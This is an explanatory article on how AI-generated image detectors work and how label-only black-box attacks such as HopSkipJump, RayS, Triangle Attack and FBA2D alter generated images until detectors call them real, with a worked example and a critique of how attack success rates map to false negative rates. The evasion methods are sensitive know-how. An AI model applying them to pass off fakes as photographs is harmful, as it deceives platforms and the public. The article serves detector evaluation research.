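# How AI-generated image detectors fail under black-box attack, and what their false negative rates show

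## What does an AI-image detector do, and how much of it can an outsider see?

An AI-generated image detector is a program that labels a picture either "generated", meaning made by a generative model such as Stable Diffusion or Midjourney, or "real", which in most research means taken by a camera. A social media platform can run one on its uploads, and a reader can use one to check a suspicious picture. Labeling a real picture "generated" is a false positive, and labeling a generated picture "real" is a false negative. Someone who wants to pass off a generated picture as a photograph may try to cause a false negative by altering the picture until the label changes. This is a black-box attack if the person has no access to the detector's internal workings.

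Detectors matter more as people get worse at spotting AI-generated images themselves. Das, in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that US adults identify images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025 the figure is 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues at Microsoft had more data but a looser test. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, they collected some 287,000 judgements from over 12,500 players of an online quiz that mixed real and generated pictures, and the players were right 62% of the time. Watermarks and signed metadata added when an image is made could show whether it was generated, but Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real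 World*, point out that these work only if everyone involved cooperates. When a picture's origin is unknown, a detector has only the pixels to examine.

### From picture to score to label

A digital picture is a list of numbers, three per pixel (red, green and blue), each usually between 0 and 255. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. A detector reduces these to a single number, the score. In *RAID*, a collection of attacked images for testing detectors, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) write the score as $f(x)$, a value between 0 and 1 representing the probability that image $x$ is generated. The detector labels the image "generated" if $f(x) \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold, and "real" otherwise. Most current detectors work this way, whatever their internal design.

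Someone has to choose the threshold. Mavali and colleagues used 0.5 for four research detectors. For HIVE, a commercial detector, they used 0.9, as the company suggests. A picture with a score of 0.7 would count as generated under the first threshold and as real under the second. The score comes from a network trained on particular images and can be far off on images from other sources, so 0.7 shouldn't be read as a true 70% chance that the picture is generated.

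### Where the score comes from

The direct way to get a score is to train a network on labelled examples. In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network (one that passes small filters across an image), on 720,000 pictures. Half were real, and half came from ProGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN), the type of generator that dominated before diffusion models. They then tested the detector on eleven generators, ten of them absent from training. The versions trained on all the data, with both random blurring and random JPEG compression of the pictures, had an average precision between 90 and 93. On this ranking measure, 100 is perfect and 50 is chance in their balanced tests. The blurring and compression made a big difference for some generators, raising the figure for BigGAN from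 72.2 to 88.2.

Such a network picks up mostly invisible traces. Many generators build a picture by enlarging a small one in stages, which leaves faint, regular patterns. To reveal these patterns, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022), in *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models*, filtered the noise out of each image, subtracted the cleaned version from the original, and averaged the residues of 1,000 images from one generator. Averaging cancels what varies between images and leaves what the generator adds every time. A Fourier transform, which sorts a signal by frequency, then shows repeating patterns as bright peaks. The peaks were strong for GANs and Stable Diffusion but much weaker for DALL·E 2. In a follow-up, *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023) found that real and synthetic images also differ in how much medium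 and fine detail they contain. Ordinary resizing and compression can erase these low-level traces. The detector that later studies test under Corvi's name is therefore a ResNet-50 without the usual shrinking step in its first layer, so that fine detail gets further into the network.

A network trained this way can miss images from other kinds of generator. In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (2023), Ojha, Li and Lee ran the Wang detector on images from diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. The detector labelled nearly all of them real. They argue that it had learned to recognise ProGAN's traces but little about real photographs, so it labelled any image without those traces as real.

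Ojha and colleagues' remedy, which later work calls UnivFD, uses CLIP without training it further. CLIP is a large model trained to match images with captions on 400 million pairs. It turns each image into 768 numbers, and a single linear layer, in effect a weighted sum, turns those into a score. Although that layer was still trained only on ProGAN images, accuracy on unfamiliar diffusion and autoregressive generators was 23 percentage points higher than the Wang detector's. *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP* (2023) adds that CLIP features depend very little on low-level traces, which should give some immunity to attacks aimed at those traces, though an attack can target something else.

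Diffusion reconstruction contrastive training (DRCT) changes the examples a detector trains on. It runs a real photograph through a diffusion model's noising and denoising process, which produces an image of the same scene with the model's traces in it. The detector learns to tell the two images apart, and because they differ in little besides their origin, it can't rely on subject matter. DRCT works with detectors built on either a convolutional network or CLIP.

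AEROBLADE needs no training. Latent diffusion models, Stable Diffusion among them, do their work on a compressed version of the image, and an autoencoder converts between the two: an encoder $E$ compresses, a decoder $D$ expands. Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024), in *AEROBLADE*, send the picture through both and measure how far the result is from the original:

$$\Delta(x) = d\big(x, D(E(x))\big)$$

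Here $d$ is a measure of visual difference. A generated image was produced by a decoder of this kind, so encoding and decoding it again changes it very little, while a photograph loses detail, especially in complex regions. A low error therefore points to a generated image, the reverse of the usual scoring. When several autoencoders are available, the method uses the smallest error. Average precision over seven generators was 0.992 out of 1. Three of the seven were Midjourney versions whose autoencoder is secret, but the Stable Diffusion 2 autoencoder was close enough to work for them.

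### Counting the mistakes

Ojha and colleagues' test of the Wang detector gives a good first example of error rates, because nobody had attacked the images. The detector was right on 3.05% of the images from a latent diffusion model and on 99.61% of the real ones. Scaled to 10,000 images of each kind:

| | Labelled "generated" | Labelled "real" |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 generated images | 305 true positives | 9,695 false negatives |
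| 10,000 real images | 39 false positives | 9,961 true negatives |

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of generated images labelled real, here 9,695 out of 10,000, or about 97%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real images labelled generated, here 0.39%. Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is 51%. Coin-flipping would give about the same accuracy, but the table shows that this detector labels almost every image real.

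A lower threshold catches more generated images but also flags more real ones, so a false negative rate (FNR) means little without the corresponding false positive rate (FPR). Many studies fix the FPR at 5% and report the share of generated images caught at that setting, the true positive rate (TPR) at 5% FPR. The FNR is 100% minus the TPR. Across the four research detectors in Mavali and colleagues' study, this TPR averaged 59.7% on unaltered images, so the average FNR was already 40.3% before any attack.

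Even a 5% false positive rate may be too high. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 pictures, of which 1,000 are generated. At the rates just given, the detector catches 597 of the generated pictures, misses 403, and flags 4,950 genuine photographs. The operator then has good reason to raise the threshold and accept more false negatives.

Researchers can compare detectors without choosing a threshold by plotting the TPR against the FPR at every threshold, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the probability that a random generated image scores higher than a random real one. An AUROC of 1 means the ranking is perfect, and 0.5 is chance. An AUROC of 0 means every generated image scores below every real one, which requires a systematic cause such as an attack. Papers often multiply the AUROC by 100, and the same four detectors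 averaged 87.5 on that scale.

A detector with a high AUROC can still produce useless labels. One that Corvi and colleagues trained on ProGAN images reached an AUROC of 94.9 on pictures from DALL·E 2, yet its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was 51.9%. It ranked the images well, but the threshold was in the wrong place. They also tested a combination of two networks on resized and compressed images. Readjusting its scores with just two real and two generated examples per generator raised average accuracy from 64.5% to 87.8%, while the AUROC stayed at 94.1. A user who sees only the label cannot tell a badly placed threshold from a detector that cannot separate the images at all.

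### Levels of access

How an attacker causes false negatives depends on how much of the detector they can see. With white-box access, the attacker has the detector's weights and can use them to compute gradients. A gradient gives, for each colour value in the image, how much a small increase would raise or lower the score, so the attacker knows which way to change every pixel. Published research detectors allow this kind of access. Wang and colleagues, for example, put their code and trained models online. If a company runs a published model unchanged without saying so, an attacker who guesses which model it is also has white-box access.

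Many commercial services offer score access. In an example from Eddoubi and colleagues, the detection service Sightengine returns the verdict "fake" with 70% confidence. Mavali and colleagues could also compute an AUROC, a metric that requires scores, from the output of HIVE's free web interface. An attacker with scores cannot compute a gradient directly but can see the score fall from one trial to the next, long before the label flips.

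If the service returns only "real" or "generated", the attacker loses that feedback. Nearly every small change to the picture returns the same label, so the attacker learns something only when the picture crosses the threshold. Checking tools that give only a verdict work this way, as do platforms that tag uploads as "AI".

Some attackers can't see the detector's output, for instance when a platform screens images silently or a newsroom keeps its detector in-house. They have to use a transfer attack, which means altering the image to fool a surrogate, a detector they have full access to, and hoping the change also fools the target. In practice, the distinction between attackers who see the output and those who don't is blurry, because when a platform deletes generated images, attackers can infer the detector's label from each removed post.

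Anyone with a detector's weights can compute its scores, and anyone with the scores and the threshold can compute its labels. "Black-box" covers any level of access short of the weights, so the term doesn't specify what an experiment allowed. Eddoubi and colleagues use it for transfer attacks on a detector the attacker never queries. *TIGA* (Du, Bao and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that steers a diffusion model while it generates. The paper calls its setting "strict" black-box, even though the attacker can query the target's confidence.

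The number of queries an attacker can make matters as well as the kind of answer the detector returns. An attacker limited to a few hundred queries is very different from one who can make many thousands, even if both see only a label. Mavali and colleagues allowed up to 500 queries in their query-based attacks on their research detectors. On HIVE's website, rate limits restricted them to a test set of 200 images.

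### How large a change is

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, usually small, that an attacker chooses to make a classifier err. If the size of the change were unlimited, the attacker could succeed by replacing the generated image with a real photograph. Experiments therefore set a limit, called a perturbation budget. Papers differ in how they count successful attacks.

The most common budget limits the change to each colour value. Mavali and colleagues use 8/255, which means no value may move by more than 8 steps out of 255. A mid-grey pixel with 128 in each colour can end up between 120 and 136, a shift of at most about 3% of the full range. Eddoubi and colleagues also released images at 16/255 and 32/255. At 32/255, the same pixel's values can range from 96 to 160. Mavali and colleagues object that a budget this large damages the image and reveals the attack.

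Other experiments limit the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared change in colour values. RMSE measures the typical change, while the cap limits the largest. Papers may state RMSE in steps or on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.05 is almost 13 steps. Mavali and colleagues report the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, which converts directly to RMSE. Their results show that two attacks under the same cap can add very different amounts of noise. With a cap of 8 steps, their standard gradient attack has an RMSE of roughly 5 steps after conversion, and their query attack has less than 1.

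An RMSE limit also lets the attacker choose where to change the image. An RMSE of 5 looks like faint grain when the change is spread evenly over the whole picture. An attacker who changes only 1% of the colour values can shift each one by 50 steps within the same limit. That is about a fifth of the full range, and the resulting specks would probably show on a clear sky.

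## How can an attacker who sees only "real" or "generated" find a change that works?

An attacker who sees only labels has to search by trial and error. Suppose $x$ is the generated image, $c(x)$ is the label the detector returns for it, and $\delta$ is a change to its colour values. The attacker wants the smallest change that flips the label:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad c(x+\delta) \neq c(x)$$

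The bars stand for the size of the change, measured as either the straight-line distance between the two images or the largest shift in any one colour value. Straight-line distance is the RMSE times the square root of the number of colour values, so reducing one reduces the other. *FBA2D* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) writes the problem this way for AI-image detectors, and its attack keeps searching until the change fits the perturbation budget. Since a detector has only two labels, any label other than "generated" is "real".

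### What a label reveals

Most small changes to an image leave its label the same, so *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) describes the attacker's problem as minimising a step function, which is flat except for sudden jumps. The jumps happen at the decision boundary, the set of images whose score is exactly at the threshold, and *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) points out that the attacker has to search near it. Each reply gives at most one bit of information, and gives the full bit only when both labels are equally likely. Far from the boundary, the attacker can already predict the label, so a query reveals little. On the boundary, a tiny random change produces either label about half the time, so every reply helps show which way the boundary runs.

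An attacker who has one image with each label needs few queries to reach the boundary between the labels. The label must change somewhere on the straight line between the two images. The attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. Ten queries of this binary search narrow the crossing down to about a thousandth of the line. The line may cross the boundary more than once, though, so the search may not find the nearest crossing. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) therefore relies on binary search alone only within a small region.

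### A worked example

Most label-only attacks follow the same outline:

1. Start from an image that the detector already labels "real".
2. Use binary search to move it towards the generated image, stopping just before the label flips.
3. Query small changes around this point and work out from the labels which way the boundary faces.
4. Move to a closer point on the boundary, and repeat until the change is small enough or the query budget runs out.

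The attacker holds an image labelled "real" throughout, so stopping early means a more visible change rather than no result.

In a simplified example, each image has only two colour values. The generated image is at (0, 0), and the detector labels an image "generated" when its first value is below 1, a rule the attacker doesn't know. The attacker starts from a real image at (3, 4), a distance of 5 from the generated one.

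| Query | Point | Label | Shortest distance so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 4) | real | 5 |
| 1 | (1.5, 2) | real | 2.5 |
| 2 | (0.75, 1) | generated | 2.5 |
| 3 | (1.13, 1.5) | real | 1.88 |
| 4 | (0.94, 1.25) | generated | 1.88 |
| 5 | (1.03, 1.38) | real | 1.72 |

The search is closing in on (1, 1.33), at a distance of 1.67. It can't find a closer point labelled "real" because it tries only points on this one line, and the nearest such point, (1, 0), lies in a different direction.

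To find that direction, the attacker takes tiny steps away from (1, 1.33) and records the label after each one. Suppose four steps point along (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, −0.6), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). The two that increase the first coordinate give "real", and the two that decrease it give "generated". The attacker adds the directions that gave "real" and subtracts those that gave "generated", which yields (2.8, 0). The second coordinates cancel, so the result points along the first axis, perpendicular to the boundary. Moving in that direction from the generated image at (0, 0), the attacker meets the boundary at (1, 0), which is the shortest possible distance, 1.

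The cancellation is exact here because the four steps are symmetric. Random steps cancel only roughly, and a real image has far more than two directions. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, work out how good such an estimate is. If the attacker tries $q$ random directions, all at right angles to each other, in an image with $n$ colour values, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimated and the true direction averages

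$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{2}{\pi}(q-1)+1\right)$$

A cosine of 1 would mean a perfect estimate, and 0 a useless one. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 colour values, 100 queries typically give a cosine of about 0.02, and 1,000 queries give about 0.065. The estimate still points slightly in the right direction on average, which is enough to make progress over many rounds. The formula also shows why researchers try to search in fewer dimensions. Searching only a hundredth of them makes the cosine ten times as large for the same number of queries, provided the useful changes lie within that hundredth.

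Real boundaries also curve, unlike the straight one in the example. *GeoDA* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) builds on earlier evidence that the boundaries of deep networks curve very little near natural images. Treating the boundary as flat is therefore a fair approximation over short distances, and repeating the estimate from each new boundary point corrects much of the remaining error.

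### How the attacks developed

Researchers developed these methods on object classifiers, which label a photograph "tiger cat" or "bus". *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, the first effective label-only attack on deep networks that classify natural photographs. Starting from an image the classifier already mislabels, the attack takes a random sideways step that keeps its distance from the original image, then a small step towards the original, and keeps the result if the label is still wrong. If far fewer than half of the sideways steps keep the wrong label, the boundary between labels isn't flat at that scale, so the attack takes shorter steps. The final changes were about as small as those from the best gradient attacks, but finding them took a great many queries.

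Throwing failed steps away added to the number of queries. A failed step also gives information about where the boundary is, and *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses it. The attack averages the successes and failures into a direction, as in the worked example, steps from the boundary into the wrong-label region along that direction, then uses binary search to move back towards the original. With the paper's rule for step length, one round in the example reduces the distance from 1.67 to 1.12, and another reduces it to 1.04.

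The HopSkipJump paper compared the two attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. After 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump's changes had a median RMSE of about 6 steps out of 255, against 24 for the Boundary Attack. After 20,000 queries, the medians were 0.6 and 1.8.

GeoDA estimates the same direction but, as in the worked example, starts from the original image and moves straight in that direction until the label flips. Rahmati and colleagues also calculate how best to divide a fixed number of queries among the rounds.

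Other attacks search over directions instead of points. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) calls this ray search, to distinguish it from HopSkipJump's boundary search. The idea comes from Cheng and colleagues' 2018 paper, which replaces the label with the distance $g(\theta)$ from the original image to the boundary in direction $\theta$. In the example, $g$ is 1.67 in the direction of (3, 4) and 1 along the first axis. Unlike the label, this distance usually changes gradually, so standard optimisation methods work on it. However, computing each value of $g$ requires a whole binary search.

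Sign-OPT avoids most of those searches. To test a slightly different direction, the attacker moves the old distance in the new direction and checks the label. In the example, moving 1.67 in the direction (0.8, 0.6) leads to (1.33, 1), which the detector labels "real", so the boundary must be closer in that direction. One query shows whether the new direction is better, but not by how much. This let Sign-OPT use a fifth to a tenth as many queries as earlier attacks.

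RayS also works without estimating a gradient. It considers only directions in which every colour value moves up or down by the same amount, which suits a budget that caps the change to each value. It starts with all values moving up, reverses large blocks of the image and then smaller ones, and keeps each reversal that brings the boundary closer. Before it runs a binary search on a new direction, it makes one query at the best distance so far. If the detector returns the original label, the new direction can't be an improvement, so RayS skips it.

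Newer ray searches refine this basic scheme. Xu and colleagues, for example, add momentum, so each update also uses the direction of earlier ones. Their attack needs fewer queries than 13 previous methods.

### The triangle step

Triangle Attack, which FBA2D adapts for detectors, uses school geometry instead of estimating a direction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Triangle Attack* (a different team from the one behind the ProGAN-trained detector), draw a triangle between the original image, the current altered image and a new candidate. Let $\beta$ be the angle at the original and $\alpha$ the angle at the candidate. By the law of sines, the candidate's distance from the original compares with the current distance as follows:

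$$\frac{r_{\text{new}}}{r_{\text{old}}} = \frac{\sin(\pi-\alpha-\beta)}{\sin\alpha}$$

In a triangle, the longer of two sides is opposite the larger angle. The candidate is therefore closer to the original when the remaining angle, $\pi-\alpha-\beta$, is smaller than $\alpha$, that is, when $\beta+2\alpha>\pi$. An attacker who picks angles that satisfy this condition knows before querying that the candidate is closer, and needs the query only to check whether the detector gives it the label the attacker wants. HopSkipJump and GeoDA use most of their queries to find a direction, while Triangle Attack can use each query to test a closer image.

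In the two-dimensional example, if the current image is (1, 1.33) and $\alpha$ is 90 degrees, the new distance is the old one times $\cos\beta$. With $\beta$ at 45 degrees, the candidate is (1.17, 0.17), at a distance of 1.18, and the detector labels it "real". At 60 degrees, the candidate is at a distance of 0.83, short of the boundary, so the detector labels it "generated". A binary search between these two angles ends near 53 degrees, at the point (1, 0).

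The example has only one plane to search, but a real image has many. The attack picks a random line through the original image, and this line and the current altered image define a plane. The attack tries a small angle on either side and abandons the plane if neither candidate gets the wrong label. A larger $\alpha$ makes the change smaller but increases the risk that the detector labels the image correctly, so the attack raises $\alpha$ after a success and lowers it after a failure.

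*Theoretical Corrections and the Leveraging of Reinforcement Learning to Enhance Triangle Attack* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes boundary shapes for which this rule goes wrong. The attack keeps lowering $\alpha$ when it should raise it, and runs out of queries without finding a solution, even though one exists. The paper's version learns from earlier queries how to adjust the angle, and achieves similar or better results with half as many queries.

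Triangle Attack works very poorly on raw pixel values, which have too many dimensions to search with random planes. Wang and colleagues therefore apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine, and search only the coarsest 10%.

### Why a noisy start fails on detectors

All of these attacks start from an image that already has the wrong label. Such an image is easy to find for an object classifier. By default, HopSkipJump blends more and more random noise into the original until the label changes, and with 1,000 categories, any of the 999 wrong ones will do. With a detector, the noisy image must be labeled "real".

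Existing attacks that use only the detector's label usually fail with random starts. *Exploring Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Face Forgery Detection* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested three, including HopSkipJump and RayS, on detectors of manipulated faces. With random starts, their success rate was close to 0%, because adding noise is a form of manipulation and the detectors usually labelled noisy faces "fake". FBA2D, by a different team, reports the same near-zero rate for Triangle Attack on detectors of AI-generated images. It suggests that this happens because the features of generated content occupy only a small region of the space of possible images. That would make it hard to turn a photograph into something the detector labels "generated", but it should make the opposite change easier, so it doesn't explain failures on generated images.

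The attacker can instead start from a real photograph, which anyone can get. *GuidedRay* (2026), a label-only attack on image classifiers, assumes the attacker has one or more reference images from the desired class. But an unrelated photograph is very different from the generated image. In the HopSkipJump experiments on ImageNet, attacks that started from a photograph in a chosen category still had a median RMSE of about 47 steps after 1,000 queries, compared with 6 for attacks that started from noise and could end in any wrong category. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright attribute this partly to the harder goal and partly to the starting image, which can leave the search stuck at a poor solution. Chen and colleagues (2023) also found that starting from another person's real face can leave visible artefacts.

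### Borrowing a start from another model

Both teams use a second model to find a better starting point. For faces, an attacker would struggle to build a good copy of the target detector without knowing its training data or which forgery methods it covers. Chen and colleagues (2023) instead use a face recognition model, which is easy to download, because they found that the intermediate features of such models correlate strongly with those of forgery detectors. They slightly adjust a real face to make its features in the recognition model less similar to those of the fake face they want to disguise. This pushes the starting image further towards "real", and a binary search then brings it as close as possible to the fake.

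On 128 test faces, the borrowed start cut the average number of queries against a ResNet-50 detector from 58 to 27. It cut the average only from 168 to 160 against a vision transformer, whose features have less in common with the recognition model's.

FBA2D first runs a gradient attack on a surrogate detector, GramNet, and averages the altered images from several successive iterations. The paper calls this average an "adversarial example soup". If the target detector labels it "real", the label-only search starts there. Otherwise, the search starts from an image of the other class.

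The attack on the surrogate changes no colour value by more than 8 steps out of 255, so the RMSE of the averaged image can't exceed about 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale. FBA2D counts successes at RMSE limits of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. If the averaged image fools the target, it already meets the two looser limits before the search begins, so only the 0.01 limit tests how far the search can shrink the change.

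FBA2D is therefore a hybrid of a label-only attack and a transfer attack. *SoK* (2023), a survey of black-box attacks, uses "hybrid" for methods that combine a surrogate with queries to the target, including those that use the surrogate to find a better starting point. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) had already proposed using a surrogate this way. An image that fools the surrogate may not fool the target, but it should be closer to doing so than the original image is. Chen and colleagues stress that FBA2D differs from ordinary transfer attacks because it uses the surrogate's output only as a starting point. The attacker needs a working detector as well as the target's labels. A published detector will do, but the starting point works best when the surrogate resembles the target. At an RMSE limit of 0.05, the surrogate's starting point was the best of those tested for most targets, but not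 for the vision transformer. The paper attributes this exception to differences between that network's design and GramNet's. The attack on face detectors also needs a second model, but that model wasn't trained to tell real images from fake ones.

### Searching in selected frequencies

Both attacks also search in frequencies instead of pixels, because real and generated images differ in how much coarse and fine detail they contain. The face attack adds random noise to the frequencies of the whole image, converts the result back to pixels, and trims any change that exceeds the current limit. FBA2D restricts the Triangle Attack search to certain frequency bands. It uses the lowest 20% of frequencies for generated images, and the lowest 10% plus the highest 10% for real images, which it tries to get labeled as generated.

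Chen and colleagues chose these bands by experiment. Against CNNSpot, their name for the Wang detector, searching the lowest 10% of frequencies succeeded on 49% of generated images at the strictest RMSE limit. Searching the lowest 20% succeeded on 69%, the lowest 30% on 61%, and the highest 10% on only 3%. Against MobileNet, a small convolutional network, widening the band from the lowest 20% to the lowest 30% raised success from 82% to 88%. The best band evidently depends on the detector, and the paper has no theory for predicting it, so an attacker facing an unfamiliar detector would have to guess the band or use queries to find it.

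## What does an attack success rate measure, and how does it relate to the false negative rate?

Papers on attacks usually report an attack success rate (ASR) rather than a false negative rate (FNR), and they define ASR differently. Someone deciding whether to trust a detector needs the FNR, which is the share of generated images that the detector labels "real". Simple arithmetic can convert some ASRs into an FNR, but not all.

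### Several measurements under one name

The attack success rate (ASR) is usually the share of correctly labelled images whose label the attack flips. In their study of face forgery detectors, Chen and colleagues (2023) considered only faces that the detector already labelled "fake" and counted a success when the label changed to "real". In *Vulnerabilities in AI-generated Image Detection*, Diao, Zhai and colleagues (2024) also left out images that the detector got wrong, but they attacked real photographs as well as generated images.

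The attack success rate depends heavily on the limits an experiment sets, so the same attack can appear strong or useless. FBA2D allows 500 queries per image. In one of its tests, HopSkipJump succeeded on 81% of images at an RMSE limit of 0.1, on 51% at 0.05 and on 0.4% at 0.01.

The rate also depends on how a paper combines the results of several attacks. *WildFakeToolBench* (2026), which tests detectors with image-processing tools collected from the web, reports both the average success rate across tools and the rate of the best tool. For a detector it calls CommForensics, the average is 22% and the best tool reaches at least 54%. An attacker who can check the label after each attempt may do better than the best single tool, since different tools can work on different images.

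RAID uses the name for something else. Eddoubi and colleagues define the ASR as the relative fall in AUROC:

$$\text{ASR} = 100 \times \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{clean}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{attacked}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{clean}}}$$

Mavali and colleagues use the same formula but call it the AUROC Drop Ratio. They leave out the ASR (by which they mean a count of successes) because it can't distinguish a powerful attack from a detector that was already weak.

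### From flips to false negatives

Suppose a detector misses a share $m$ of generated images before any attack, and the attack flips a share $s$ of the ones it caught. If the images it already missed stay missed, then

$$\text{FNR under attack} = m + (1-m)\,s$$

Two very different detectors can end up with the same FNR:

| Out of 1,000 generated images | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed before the attack | 100 | 500 |
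| Caught before the attack | 900 | 500 |
| Flipped by the attack | 720 (80%) | 320 (64%) |
| Missed under attack | 820 | 820 |

Both detectors have an FNR of 82% under attack. Their flip rates differ because detector A caught more of the images before the attack, so the attack had to flip more of them to reach the same FNR. A paper that reported only the flip rates, 80% for A and 64% for B, would make B look safer, although B misses as many attacked images as A and five times as many unaltered ones.

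Diao and colleagues' results contain a more extreme case. They trained a vision transformer to detect images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then attacked it with images altered to fool a different detector. They also tested it on images from generators it had never seen, including Midjourney and a diffusion model called ADM. The FNRs below follow from their accuracy and flip rates:

| Generator | Caught before attack | Flip rate | FNR before | FNR under attack |
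|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 99.3% | 29.0% | 0.7% | 29.5% |
| Midjourney | 17.4% | 96.1% | 82.6% | 99.3% |
| ADM | 0.9% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |

The attack's flip rate is highest on ADM images, but it raises the false negative rate there by less than one percentage point. It raises the false negative rate most on Stable Diffusion images, where its flip rate is lowest. Diao and colleagues conclude that it is futile to test robustness on images the detector already fails to recognise.

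This is a version of the problem that Mavali and colleagues raise. Their objection applies most directly when a paper counts every attacked image that ends up labelled "real", including those the detector would have missed anyway. Counting only flips excludes those images, but it doesn't fully separate the strength of the attack from the weakness of the detector, because a weak detector may have caught many images by a narrow margin, and those are easy to flip. Reporting $m$ and $s$ together addresses more of the objection than reporting either alone.

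The formula's assumption that missed images stay missed holds for an attacker who can see the label, because there is no reason to alter an image that already passes. It can fail for a transfer attack, in which the attacker alters every image without seeing the result. Some changes push the score the wrong way, so the detector may catch a few images it had missed. If it catches a share $r$ of them, the FNR is $m(1-r) + (1-m)s$. For detector B, an $r$ of 10% would lower the FNR from 82% to 77%. A paper avoids the problem by running the detector on all the altered images and counting the misses directly.

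### Mixing in real photographs

Many experiments also alter real photographs to make the detector label them "generated". Successful attacks of this kind produce false positives rather than false negatives, and they could cause a different kind of harm, such as discrediting a genuine news picture. An ASR that combines both kinds of attack can hide the false positive and false negative rates.

Diao and colleagues report separate rates for generated images and photographs for several detectors. Against FreqNet, which looks for traces of generation in an image's frequencies, their attack flipped the verdict on 88.4% of generated images and 5.8% of photographs, for a combined ASR of 47.1%. Against UnivFD, it flipped the verdict on 1.7% of generated images and 31.5% of photographs, for a combined ASR of 16.6%. An attacker who wants to pass off generated images as photographs would find FreqNet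 an easy target and UnivFD a very hard one. The combined rates greatly understate this difference.

Combined rates are even less informative when most of the images a detector classifies correctly are photographs. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) ran existing detectors at their default thresholds on 1,000 photographs and 1,000 generated images. Seven of them recognised over 96% of the photographs but at most 5.5% of the generated images. FreqNet, for example, got 995 photographs and 53 generated images right. The paper defines the ASR as the share of correctly classified images that flip, so 95% of the images counted in FreqNet's ASR are photographs. An attack that flipped all 53 generated images but no photographs would have an ASR of only 5%.

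### What a fall in AUROC can hide

RAID's definition has no such denominator, because the AUROC compares scores and doesn't count labels, but it has a different scale. If an attack reduces a detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.50, the detector ranks images no better than chance, yet the "ASR" is only 44%. For a detector that starts at 0.70, the same drop to 0.50 gives 29%. The figure reaches 100% only when the AUROC is 0. It can also be negative, so it shouldn't be read as a share of images. In one of Eddoubi and colleagues' transfer tests, the AUROC rose slightly, to 0.74, for an "ASR" of −4.5%.

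Whether an experiment also attacks photographs matters a great deal here. Take a detector with a threshold of 0.5, two generated images and two photographs. Suppose an attack can shift any score by 0.45 in the direction the attacker wants:

| | Scores of generated images | Scores of photographs | AUROC | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.90, 0.70 | 0.40, 0.20 | 1 | 0% |
| Attack on generated images only | 0.45, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.20 | 0.75 | 100% |
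| Attack on both | 0.45, 0.25 | 0.85, 0.65 | 0 | 100% |

RAID's formula gives 25% for the attack on generated images and 100% for the attack on both, although the detector misses every generated image in both cases. RAID and Mavali and colleagues' main experiments alter photographs and generated images together, so an AUROC near 0 in their results reflects tampering with the photographs too. On a real platform, almost all photographs come from people who aren't trying to fool a detector. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) alters only the generated images for this reason. Its AUROCs are therefore a better guide to how a detector would perform on a real platform, and they aren't directly comparable with RAID's.

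The AUROC can also stay high while the FNR rises sharply. Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, used a CLIP-based detector's gradients to attack it, altering only a strip along the bottom of each generated image. The AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.938, a drop of about 6% by RAID's formula, while the FNR on the same images rose from 1.0% to 35.6%.

Label-only attacks are especially likely to produce this pattern. They stop close to the decision boundary, so the altered images score just below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, every attacked image scores 0.49, and every photograph scores below 0.4. The detector then misses every generated image, but its AUROC is still 1.

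The AUROC is still useful because the FNR measures the detector only at its present threshold, and the AUROC gives some idea of whether a better one exists. In this example the operator could lower the threshold to 0.45 and catch every generated image, at least until the attackers adapted. If the AUROC falls to 0.5 or below in a test that alters only generated images, adjusting the threshold won't help much.

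### Choosing and fixing the threshold

Eddoubi and colleagues leave accuracy out of their main attack results because they had not calibrated the detectors' thresholds for their images. Omitting it is reasonable when comparing detectors in research, but people who use a detector get labels based on whatever threshold the service has set.

The choice of threshold can greatly change the false negative rate (FNR). On one set of attacked images in Mavali and colleagues' test, the commercial detector HIVE missed 18% of generated pictures at the company's suggested threshold and 70% at a 5% false positive rate (FPR). At the suggested threshold, HIVE also wrongly flagged 31% of the real photographs, which the researchers had altered as well.

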